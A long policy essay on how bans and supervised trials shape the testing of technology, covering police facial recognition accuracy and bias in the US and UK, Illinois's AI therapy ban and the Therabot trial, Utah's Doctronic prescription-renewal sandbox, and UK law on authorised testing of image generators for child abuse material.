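In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had other agencies run facial recognition searches for them despite their cities' bans. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since the city's 2020 ban, some of which seemed to identify a suspect. San Francisco's police department said its officers' requests were unauthorised and broke the city's ordinance.

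The bans probably reduced use a great deal, since only eighteen searches are known from two large cities over several years. But that count is a minimum, because officers have a good reason not to record a search they know is illegal. Nobody can calculate an error rate from searches like these.

In July 2022 the New Orleans city council replaced its ban with a rule that let police request facial recognition searches in violent crime cases and required them to report on the searches. Politico obtained nearly a year of the records in 2023. Of 15 completed searches, nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Fifteen searches are too few for a reliable error rate, but the public learned more from them than from four years of San Francisco's ban.

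These records were badly incomplete. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that a private group, Project NOLA, had been running live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras in the city and sending alerts to officers' phones. The alerts began in 2023, and the police left them out of their reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025.

When San Francisco passed its ban, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Fortune (2019) that good oversight could ensure that police used the technology appropriately. A reporting rule can fail too, as it did in New Orleans. The council there could count the searches that police requested through the official channel, but most of the scanning happened on a network the city didn't own.

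### The London trials

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, at places including the Notting Hill Carnival and a shopping centre in Stratford. In each, officers searched for real suspects and could arrest them. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, which Fussey watched from the control rooms and the street.

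The software produced 46 alerts, of which 42 were suitable for analysis:

| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers decided that the match wasn't credible | 16 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped someone, and it was the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped someone, and it was the right person | 8 |

Only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%, were verifiably correct. The real share could be somewhat higher, since nobody checked the identities of the people officers ignored or lost. But of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 were the wrong person.

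The software's error rate is much lower when measured as false alerts per passer-by. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for an earlier version. This rate can be low even when most alerts are wrong, because wanted people are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. At 1 in 1,000, the software would produce about ten false alerts. If it also spotted 72% of wanted people, as the earlier version did, it would produce fewer than four correct alerts, so about three-quarters of its alerts would be wrong.

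Fussey and Murray also found that officers tended to favour making a stop, even though briefings had told them that a match was never enough to confirm someone's identity. In one deployment in Romford, officers on the street saw the alerts on handheld devices. They often overruled the control room's decisions not to stop someone, but never its decisions to stop someone.

The watchlists also had faults. Officers sometimes stopped people over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for something minor that probably wouldn't have put them on the list. NIST's tests of algorithms would not reveal any of these problems.

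### The Bridges judgment

South Wales Police ran the other main British trial, and Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took the force to court over it. The force had deployed the technology 70 times and scanned Bridges twice, once at a protest, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections* (Goulding, 2021). Goulding was a solicitor at Liberty, the civil liberties group that represented Bridges.

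Bridges lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges found that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was flawed. They also held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect different groups.

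The court found that the police had never done enough to check whether the software was biased, but it made no finding that the software was biased. The police had argued that there was no evidence of bias when the trial started, but the equality duty required them to look for it. The manufacturer's refusal to share details of how it had trained the software did not excuse them. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a dispute about whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm, and the court held that the government does.

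The force had tried to show that its false alerts were spread fairly between groups, but the judges pointed out that nobody could tell this from the alerts alone. If half the false alerts concern women, that might be fair in a crowd that is half women but not in one that is mostly men. The software deleted the face of anyone who didn't match the watchlist almost immediately, so nobody knew the mix of people in the crowd. This protects privacy, but nobody can tell whether the system is biased, even after thousands of deployments.

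San Francisco bars its police from testing facial recognition, while police in England and Wales can use it only if they take reasonable steps to check it for bias. Goudie (2020) notes in *PSED* that the public sector equality duty governs how a public body makes a decision and doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. A force could therefore find some bias, consider it properly and still use the technology.

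### Measuring errors by race and sex

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, didn't know who was in the crowd, so it added about 400 people whose details it knew. It recruited them mainly through agencies for actors and extras, and sent them past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Their faces weren't on the police watchlist, so they couldn't set off an alert for officers to act on. Mansfield, who wrote up the results for the laboratory, later ran the video against a separate watchlist of 178,000 images.

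At its usual setting, the software recognised recruits on the test watchlist 89% of the time. Mansfield estimated that a police watchlist of 10,000 people would produce a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by. If a crowd of 10,000 included five wanted people, nearly three-quarters of the alerts would be correct, compared with about a quarter for the older version.

Bias depended on the match threshold, which is how similar two faces must look before the software reports a match. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.56 raised the share of wanted people recognised to 94%, but the software then falsely matched 22 Black, eight Asian and three white recruits, although white people had made 45% of the walks past the cameras. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60, where the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

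That is less reassuring than it sounds, because only seven people had a false match at 0.60, too few to show that the system treats everyone equally. All seven were Black or Asian, which would have happened only about 1.5% of the time if everyone had been equally at risk. My calculation isn't the test that Mansfield used, and comparisons chosen after seeing the results will turn up some coincidences.

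Some of the findings depended on testing in a real street. On the most crowded day, the software recognised 91% of taller recruits but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. In Cardiff the heat made the cameras fail, and the replacement did badly until the researchers adjusted its settings. But the study left out the officers, so it couldn't show how often a false alert would lead to a stop.

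The most serious bias came to light in a test with no crowd. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software that British police use to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Researchers ran photographs of the same recruits against about 180,000 images. They measured how often the software found the right person and, when that person wasn't in the database, how often it returned someone else:

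| Match threshold | Right person found | False match for a white person | For an Asian person | For a Black man | For a Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate of false matches for Black people was 5.5%, more than 100 times the rate for white people. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the white figure comes from roughly one false match, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The person at risk is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the picture and may become a suspect as a result.

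Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches in this test, but the system then missed about 8% of the people it should have found (13% for Black people). According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the bias had been known for more than a year before it became public in December 2025. Forces had successfully argued against a measure that reduced it, complaining that they were getting fewer potential suspects. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that it had learned of the bias only the previous week.

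A test prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and while the police kept the old setting, this one prevented none.

### From trial to permanent use

British police trials of live facial recognition turned into regular use without a clear end. Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against surveillance, traces the technology's spread from the first trials in 2016 to ten forces that now own it and use it regularly. In 2021 the government rejected a parliamentary committee's call to suspend its use until there was a law and police had dealt with concerns about bias and effectiveness, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium*.

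The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Croydon, in south London, where police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures for a six-month pilot that ended in March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that by June the Metropolitan Police was planning to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people.

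The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. This doesn't show that the cameras worked, because crime might have fallen anyway or moved to the next neighbourhood. The announcement gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, which a trial designed to measure their effect would have included.

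In the same announcement, on 4 November, the government promised a specific law on police facial recognition, compulsory independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The law will come about ten years after Britain's first trial. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular technology worked well enough. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also mentions differences in practice between the forces he had observed. A replacement for the biased database software won't be available to forces until 2027.

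Facial recognition is also spreading beyond the police. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that Preston and North Tyneside councils were each operating more than 100 facial recognition cameras to deal with crime and antisocial behaviour.

Critics think this was predictable. A police trial with a live watchlist is already policing, since officers stop real people, some of whom go to prison. The police can present any arrests to ministers as a success, and if there are mistakes, they can say that it was only a trial and that the next version will be better. StopWatch, which campaigns on police stops, accuses forces of repeatedly introducing biometric surveillance before looking for a legal justification.

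Mixing research with policing also makes consent nearly meaningless. Volunteers in a medical study can withdraw, but Fussey and Murray found that officers treated people who avoided the cameras as suspicious. In some places, avoiding the cameras meant an 18-minute detour.

The main reply is that nobody would have known about these errors without operational trials. That is true of the wrongful stops, the officers' habit of overruling the control room and the out-of-date watchlists, but the National Physical Laboratory found the worst racial bias using photographs of people who had consented. San Francisco's police could have learned about a similar fault without scanning strangers, if the law had allowed the test.

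Researchers can also do part of a street trial without any policing. Fussey and Murray mention that police in Berlin used a watchlist of volunteers, and that researchers in the United States tested the technology in live conditions without a police response. They couldn't tell whether either option had been considered in London. Researchers can also reuse the 2022 recordings to test a new algorithm, so they don't always need to record a new crowd. They have since used the same data and method on another live system, according to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

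I think this makes a ban on all police testing hard to justify as a way to prevent errors. A city could forbid searches for real suspects and still allow tests on volunteers, which would expose nobody else to a wrongful arrest. The case for trials on a live watchlist is weaker. Some faults appear only when officers act on real alerts, but a trial meant to find them should have an end date and a defined result that would make the police stop. London's trial had no clear plan even for judging whether the technology was useful.

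Ordinary use can also provide evidence if someone outside the police examines it. Essex Police paused its cameras after a University of Cambridge study found racial bias, according to Liberty's *Facial Recognition*. But the figures that forces publish usually leave out the wanted people the software failed to flag. McMillan (2026), in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*, reports that police in Peterborough scanned 56,534 faces over two days and got ten alerts, nine of them correct. One false alert in that many scans implies a true false alert rate probably below about 1 in 12,000, a large improvement on 2019. Nobody knows how many wanted people the software missed, or whether it missed some groups more than others.

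### Why better accuracy may not help

More accurate software can still produce more false alerts in total if police scan many more people. In 2026 the British government was spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

A more basic objection is that a perfect system might be worse than a faulty one, because it would reliably identify who attends a protest, a mosque or an abortion clinic. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* warned that face surveillance would discourage people from taking part in civic life, an effect that doesn't depend on false matches. On this view the scan itself is the harm, and the only way to reduce it is to scan fewer people. Nearly all of the 470,000 people who passed the Croydon cameras were of no interest to the police, and a more accurate system would still have scanned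 them.

San Francisco's supervisors partly relied on this argument. Their ordinance refers to racial injustice, but also to people's ability to live "free of continuous government monitoring", a concern that a better score in a NIST test wouldn't address.

Supporters of the technology can reply that people accept ordinary security cameras, and that police delete the faces of those who don't match. They can also point to the victims of the people police catch. One of the men arrested in Croydon was a registered sex offender who went to prison for two years. Whether such arrests justify scanning everyone else is a political question, but the answer depends partly on facts that a trial could establish. Human rights law requires an intrusion on privacy to be necessary and proportionate, so the police need to show that facial recognition catches people they wouldn't have caught otherwise. If a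 properly designed trial found that it didn't, the case for scanning crowds would fail, even if the software was accurate.

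## Illinois's ban on AI therapy and Utah's supervised trials

Testing a therapy chatbot mainly endangers the people who choose to use it, rather than bystanders. Those users may be severely depressed and unable to recognise bad advice. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Utah instead lets selected companies offer AI health services under contracts that suspend particular rules and require the companies to report what happens.

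### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect as soon as the governor signed it. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Therapists may still use AI for paperwork, such as scheduling appointments, processing insurance claims and keeping notes, as long as they take full responsibility for what it produces. If a therapist records a session and uses AI to help with the notes, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting a general terms-of-use page doesn't count. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. A therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically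 with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this last ban would stop a therapist from using software that listens to a session and warns that the client may be suicidal, even if the therapist decided how to respond.

The Illinois law was meant to protect jobs as well as consumers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement of the law's aims that includes "protecting the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Better evidence that a chatbot was safe wouldn't protect those jobs, and might make the threat to them look worse.

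The Act has no exemption for research. A university that recruited depressed Illinois residents to test a chatbot as a treatment would probably be offering therapy to the public without a licensed professional conducting it. Putting a psychologist in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because the Act forbids psychologists to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even if the clients consent. The researchers could argue that a small, closed trial isn't an offer "to the public", but the university's lawyers might not want to risk a penalty of $10,000 per violation. The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how the law would treat a trial run by psychiatrists.

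The Act bans deployment and probably most field trials in Illinois. Engineers there can presumably still test a chatbot on simulated patients, since nobody receives therapy in such a test, and researchers can run trials in other states.

### What Illinois doesn't measure

The Act doesn't require anyone to collect data on harm, such as reports of bad outcomes or counts of people who turn to a chatbot because they can't get a therapist. The state's licensing department may learn about individual cases, since it can investigate suspected violations and must consider the degree of harm when it sets a penalty.

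In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025), McBain and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had used AI chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. That is about 5.4 million people nationally, or roughly 200,000 in Illinois if the state is typical. The survey came a few months before Illinois's ban, but people there can still ask ChatGPT for this kind of advice. The Act doesn't punish them for it, and it exempts public self-help materials that don't "purport to offer therapy". The maker of a general chatbot could argue that its product is covered by this exemption or that it offers no therapy at all.

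The ban therefore removes products that companies sell as therapy, while general chatbots used for the same purpose stay available. If a specialised product would have been safer per use, some of its users are now worse off. Supporters of the ban can reply that the word "therapy" makes people trust a chatbot more than they should, and that companies were selling such products without good evidence. That is a fair complaint about untested products, but the Act also bans well-tested ones.

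### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College had published a trial of a therapy chatbot in March 2025, just over four months before the governor signed Illinois's law. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot, a chatbot that the team had built for the purpose, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The first group used the chatbot for more than six hours on average. After four weeks, the average changes in symptom scores were:

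| Problem | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.1 | −2.6 |
| Generalised anxiety | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.8 | −1.7 |

The three questionnaires use different scales, so only the numbers within a row are comparable. The gaps were still there after eight weeks.

The waiting list matters because people with depression often improve without treatment, especially if they join a study when they feel at their worst. Without that comparison group, a company that gave its app to 106 people would have reported the 6.1-point improvement in the first row, even though about 2.6 of those points would probably have occurred without the app.

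Staff also read the chatbot's messages after it sent them. They had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot, and the same software might do worse if a company sold it without supervision. Developers can also learn from the corrections which faults to fix and how much supervision the product needs.

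Doing better than a waiting list is easy, though, and the trial can't show whether Therabot works better than a human therapist, a general chatbot or six hours of any friendly attention. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is. The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, who are probably the people a bad reply could hurt most. And 106 users are too few to rule out rare but serious harm. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, the rule of three would only have put the rate below about 3%.

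The next step would normally be a larger trial against a tougher comparison. The researchers could run one in most of the United States, but they should probably exclude Illinois residents.

### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can agree to adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only if the agency that enforces the rule consents. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that these agreements can include fines, compensation for users, and a "cure period", which gives a company time to correct a violation.

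One early agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (April 2026) described a youth therapy programme that some schools were testing under a waiver of licensing requirements. Illinois would probably treat such a programme as illegal therapy. A 2025 Utah law also allows companies to sell mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to a machine and follow limits on selling users' information. A company there therefore doesn't necessarily need a waiver to reach the public.

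Utah's best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and wanted its software to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and Doctronic can request one extension of up to 12 more. Either side can end it at any time. The state promises not to punish Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as it follows the contract, but patients can still sue.

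The waiver covers only state rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

### How the AI renews a prescription

A patient opens a free account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks that the names match, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

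Next, the software asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working and whether the patient has had side effects or new illnesses. It also checks for allergies and dangerous interactions with other drugs. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. The software can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from AI and can ask a doctor to review it, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

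Human review becomes lighter as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase with weaker oversight, in which the company checks only 10% of cases. If that is right, no doctor would look at most phase 2 patients' renewals at any stage.

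Each month Doctronic has to tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any injury it learns of and submit a final report within 30 days of the end of the contract.

Phase 1 is similar to testing a car with a safety driver, since a person can stop each mistake before it does damage. But Phase 1 provides more information, because the software decides before the doctor reviews the case, and the state can compare the software's decision with the doctor's.

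### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and sent the other 280 to a doctor. The doctors thought 87 of those 280 referrals were too cautious. Among the 720 recommendations, the first doctor agreed with about 655 (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and agreed with the AI on all but about 22. The state therefore reported that at least one doctor agreed with 97% of the AI's recommendations.

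*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the review "very reasonable". The review's method raised the 97% figure, though, because the second doctor checked only the cases in which the first had objected. If a second doctor had looked at the other 655 cases and objected to 9% of them, about 83% of the recommendations would have satisfied both doctors.

The doctors also worked with Doctronic, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could also miss anything it had failed to ask about. Utah has since started an independent review.

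Another blog post, *If it looks like a press release*, criticized the state for giving percentages without saying how many patients they were based on. If doctors agreed with 91 recommendations out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%, whereas if they agreed with 910 out of 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%. Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch, so either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state had decided not to let it advance.

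The pilot has at least produced a lower figure than the company's earlier research. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which the AI's treatment plan matched the human clinician's 99.2% of the time. Renewing a prescription is a different task, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but 99% would have been too high an expectation for the pilot, where agreement was 91%.

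About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office replied that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that a hard stop blocked controlled substances. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because someone trying to deceive the software isn't a typical user, and in phase 3 a doctor would probably never see that person's request.

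The office also admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had left most measurements of benefit for later phases, after the pilot had established safety.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had started. In April it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and reprimanded the board for writing its letter outside a public meeting. The board later ratified the letter unanimously at a meeting.

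The state's answer was a good defence of phase 1, but many critics worried more about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians argued in its own letter that agreement between the AI and the doctors reviewing it doesn't establish that the AI is safe without their review.

The arithmetic supports that concern. Even if all 1,250 patients in the first two phases came through unharmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 417. At that rate, if a million patients each renewed once, about 2,400 would be seriously harmed. The real rate is probably much lower, but the first two phases include too few patients to show this. Monthly samples in phase 3 would eventually cover far more people, but a doctor would usually find an error only after the patient had collected the pills.

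The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took the clinical objections more seriously in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published on 6 May. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, whereas a full medical record might also show failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. The office acknowledged that this missing information matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot treats. But doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record too, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider who would hold one. The office therefore decided against making records compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if they refused both.

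The memo's own examples weaken the office's argument that records would add little safety because the pilot had already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. The memo gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which recent test results are useful, and both were on Doctronic's list.

The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, although Doctronic's staff and the state's own clinical experts had allowed it before the launch. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic would also have to change its terms of service, which stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and generally capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides later shown to the board, lists the removal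 of one drug and clearer terms on liability among the pilot's improvements.

These corrections are probably the best evidence for Utah's approach. The state found problems while a doctor was still checking every prescription, and it could fix them by amending a contract. But it would have found some of them sooner if it had asked the medical board before the launch.

### The case for sandboxes

In *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truby, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue that regulators should combine sandboxes with strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product does even if it was careful. They worry that strict liability alone would discourage companies from making useful products. In a sandbox, a company can find faults while few people are exposed to them, and the regulator learns how the technology works before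 writing permanent rules.

Pairing a sandbox with liability matters because the sandbox removes some of the rules that normally protect people. Utah kept patients' right to sue but didn't adopt strict liability, and at first it overlooked terms of service meant to limit what an injured patient could recover. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

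Another argument for sandboxes is that existing rules hurt people too. The office's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed. A ban on AI renewals would prevent the AI's errors but wouldn't help any of these people. But many of them miss doses because of cost, forgetfulness or side effects, which a faster renewal wouldn't fix. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug. Nobody will know how many missed doses the AI prevents until the pilot measures this.

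### The case against sandboxes

Even a well-run pilot may recruit unrepresentative patients. Doctronic's patients chose to use an AI service and were able to photograph a label and prove their identity online. They may be younger or more careful than the patients who would use it if their pharmacy made it the normal route. The office concedes in its memo that it doesn't know how this self-selection affects the results. The pilot also has no comparison group, so if patients take their medicine regularly, the state can't tell whether they would have done so without the service.

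The office's official aims also include both protecting the public and fostering innovation, which can conflict. The contract says that the state doesn't endorse Doctronic and bars the company from advertising the agreement without permission, but the Utah Department of Commerce publicised it in a news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Three months later, the state assured the medical board that it did not promote any private company. Officials who have publicly praised the partnership may find it awkward to report that the product failed.

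Sandboxes can help companies raise money. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that financial companies that entered Britain's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. The extra funding may be good for competition, but it doesn't show that the companies' customers were safer.

Publication is another weak point. The state has released more than it had to, including the contract and a critical letter from its own medical board. But the contract doesn't oblige Doctronic to publish anything, and the state treats the company's application as a protected record. In a post titled *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, Doctronic promises to publish peer-reviewed results and describes Utah as the start of "something much larger". A company has less reason to keep such a promise if the results are bad. To address this problem, medical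 journals generally refuse to publish trials that researchers didn't register in advance, since registration lets outsiders notice when results aren't published.

A pilot can also expand before anyone has decided whether it worked, as police trials of facial recognition did in Britain. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Other states have their own sandboxes, and EU law provides for them too. A bill in Congress, as described by the law firm Hooper Lundy, would allow federal waivers of up to ten years, and a waiver that long would look more like a deployment than a trial.

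In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that this time the state announced outside evaluators at the start.

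Outside evaluators could fix several of these problems if the contracts gave them enough power. Utah could copy the Therabot trial by offering a service to a random half of applicants while the rest renew their prescriptions the usual way for three months. Comparing missed doses in the two groups would show whether the AI helps, and a few hundred patients might be enough. Finding rare injuries would still require tracking what happened to many thousands of patients.

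## Testing image generators for child abuse material under UK law

The Illinois ban on AI therapy stops companies from selling the product and probably stops trials as a side effect. In Britain, it is a crime to make or possess a sexual image of a child, so a company couldn't check whether its AI image generator would produce one without risking prosecution, although it could still release the generator unchecked.

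### How a ban on images became a ban on tests

Parliament wrote these laws to punish people who make, share and collect abuse images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any image that "appears to be a photograph", whatever tool produced it, so it applies to realistic AI images too. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, this meant that neither developers nor child protection charities could test models directly, and most companies had to use "indirect and imperfect methods". (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.)

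Testing an image generator for child abuse material exposed a company to a legal risk that it could avoid by not testing. A safety tester who got a model to produce an illegal image risked the same charge as anyone else who made one. If the company released the model without the test, it generally committed no offence, and any later charge would fall on the user who made an image.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) states that developers "can't carry out safety testing". Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, was more cautious in *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a letter to another peer, where he wrote that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". The legal risk alone would deter most companies, since few lawyers would advise staff to risk a conviction for a child sexual offence.

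The law restricted the software much less. Offenders take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The UK government's May 2026 factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), acknowledges that these specialised models were "not currently illegal". The new Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years. An August 2026 copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) shows that this offence was not yet in force. The government expects that, once in force, it will not affect the developers of general-purpose models.

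Companies that release image generators have some duties, such as the Online Safety Act's requirement that online services find and remove illegal content. But removal happens after someone has made the image, and the duty doesn't require anyone to find out beforehand what the model can do.

Excluding pregnant women from drug trials produced a similar gap, but doctors had trial results from other adults. The law blocked the most direct test of image generators altogether.

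### What the testing defence would allow

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would give authorised testers a defence. The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests of generators for child abuse images. The amendment extended that power to other illegal material and is now sections 111 and 112 of the Act.

The Act lets the Secretary of State authorise "persons" to carry out tests and sets no qualifications for them. The government has mentioned AI developers as possible testers, along with charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says officials in the Home Office or another department could also carry out tests. AISI expects the number of testers to be small.

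An authorised person could test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigate whether somebody built or adapted it for that purpose. The defence can cover these kinds of offence:

- making, sharing or possessing indecent images of children, and possessing a specialised generator once that becomes a crime
- possessing extreme pornography, including the Act's new offence on images of strangulation
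- creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent
- publishing obscene material and possessing written advice on how to abuse children

The last item extends the defence beyond image generators, so a developer could also use it to check whether a chatbot gives advice on grooming. The list includes equivalent offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and ministers can change it by regulation.

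The Act leaves the conditions of an authorisation to later regulations, which can also let ministers suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the rules. In the House of Lords, Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. The government planned to gather experts in AI and child safety to help develop safeguards designed to protect researchers and sensitive data and to prevent leaks.

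Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they won't vote on individual testers. The memorandum argues that the conditions will be technical and that the government may need to add testers quickly. That is sensible, but section 111 doesn't require the government to publish the testers' names or findings.

### Why testers still can't rely on it

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and sections 111 and 112 took effect on 29 June. But section 111 only gives ministers the power to create a defence by regulation. Until they do, a developer who makes an illegal image during a test has no more protection than before.

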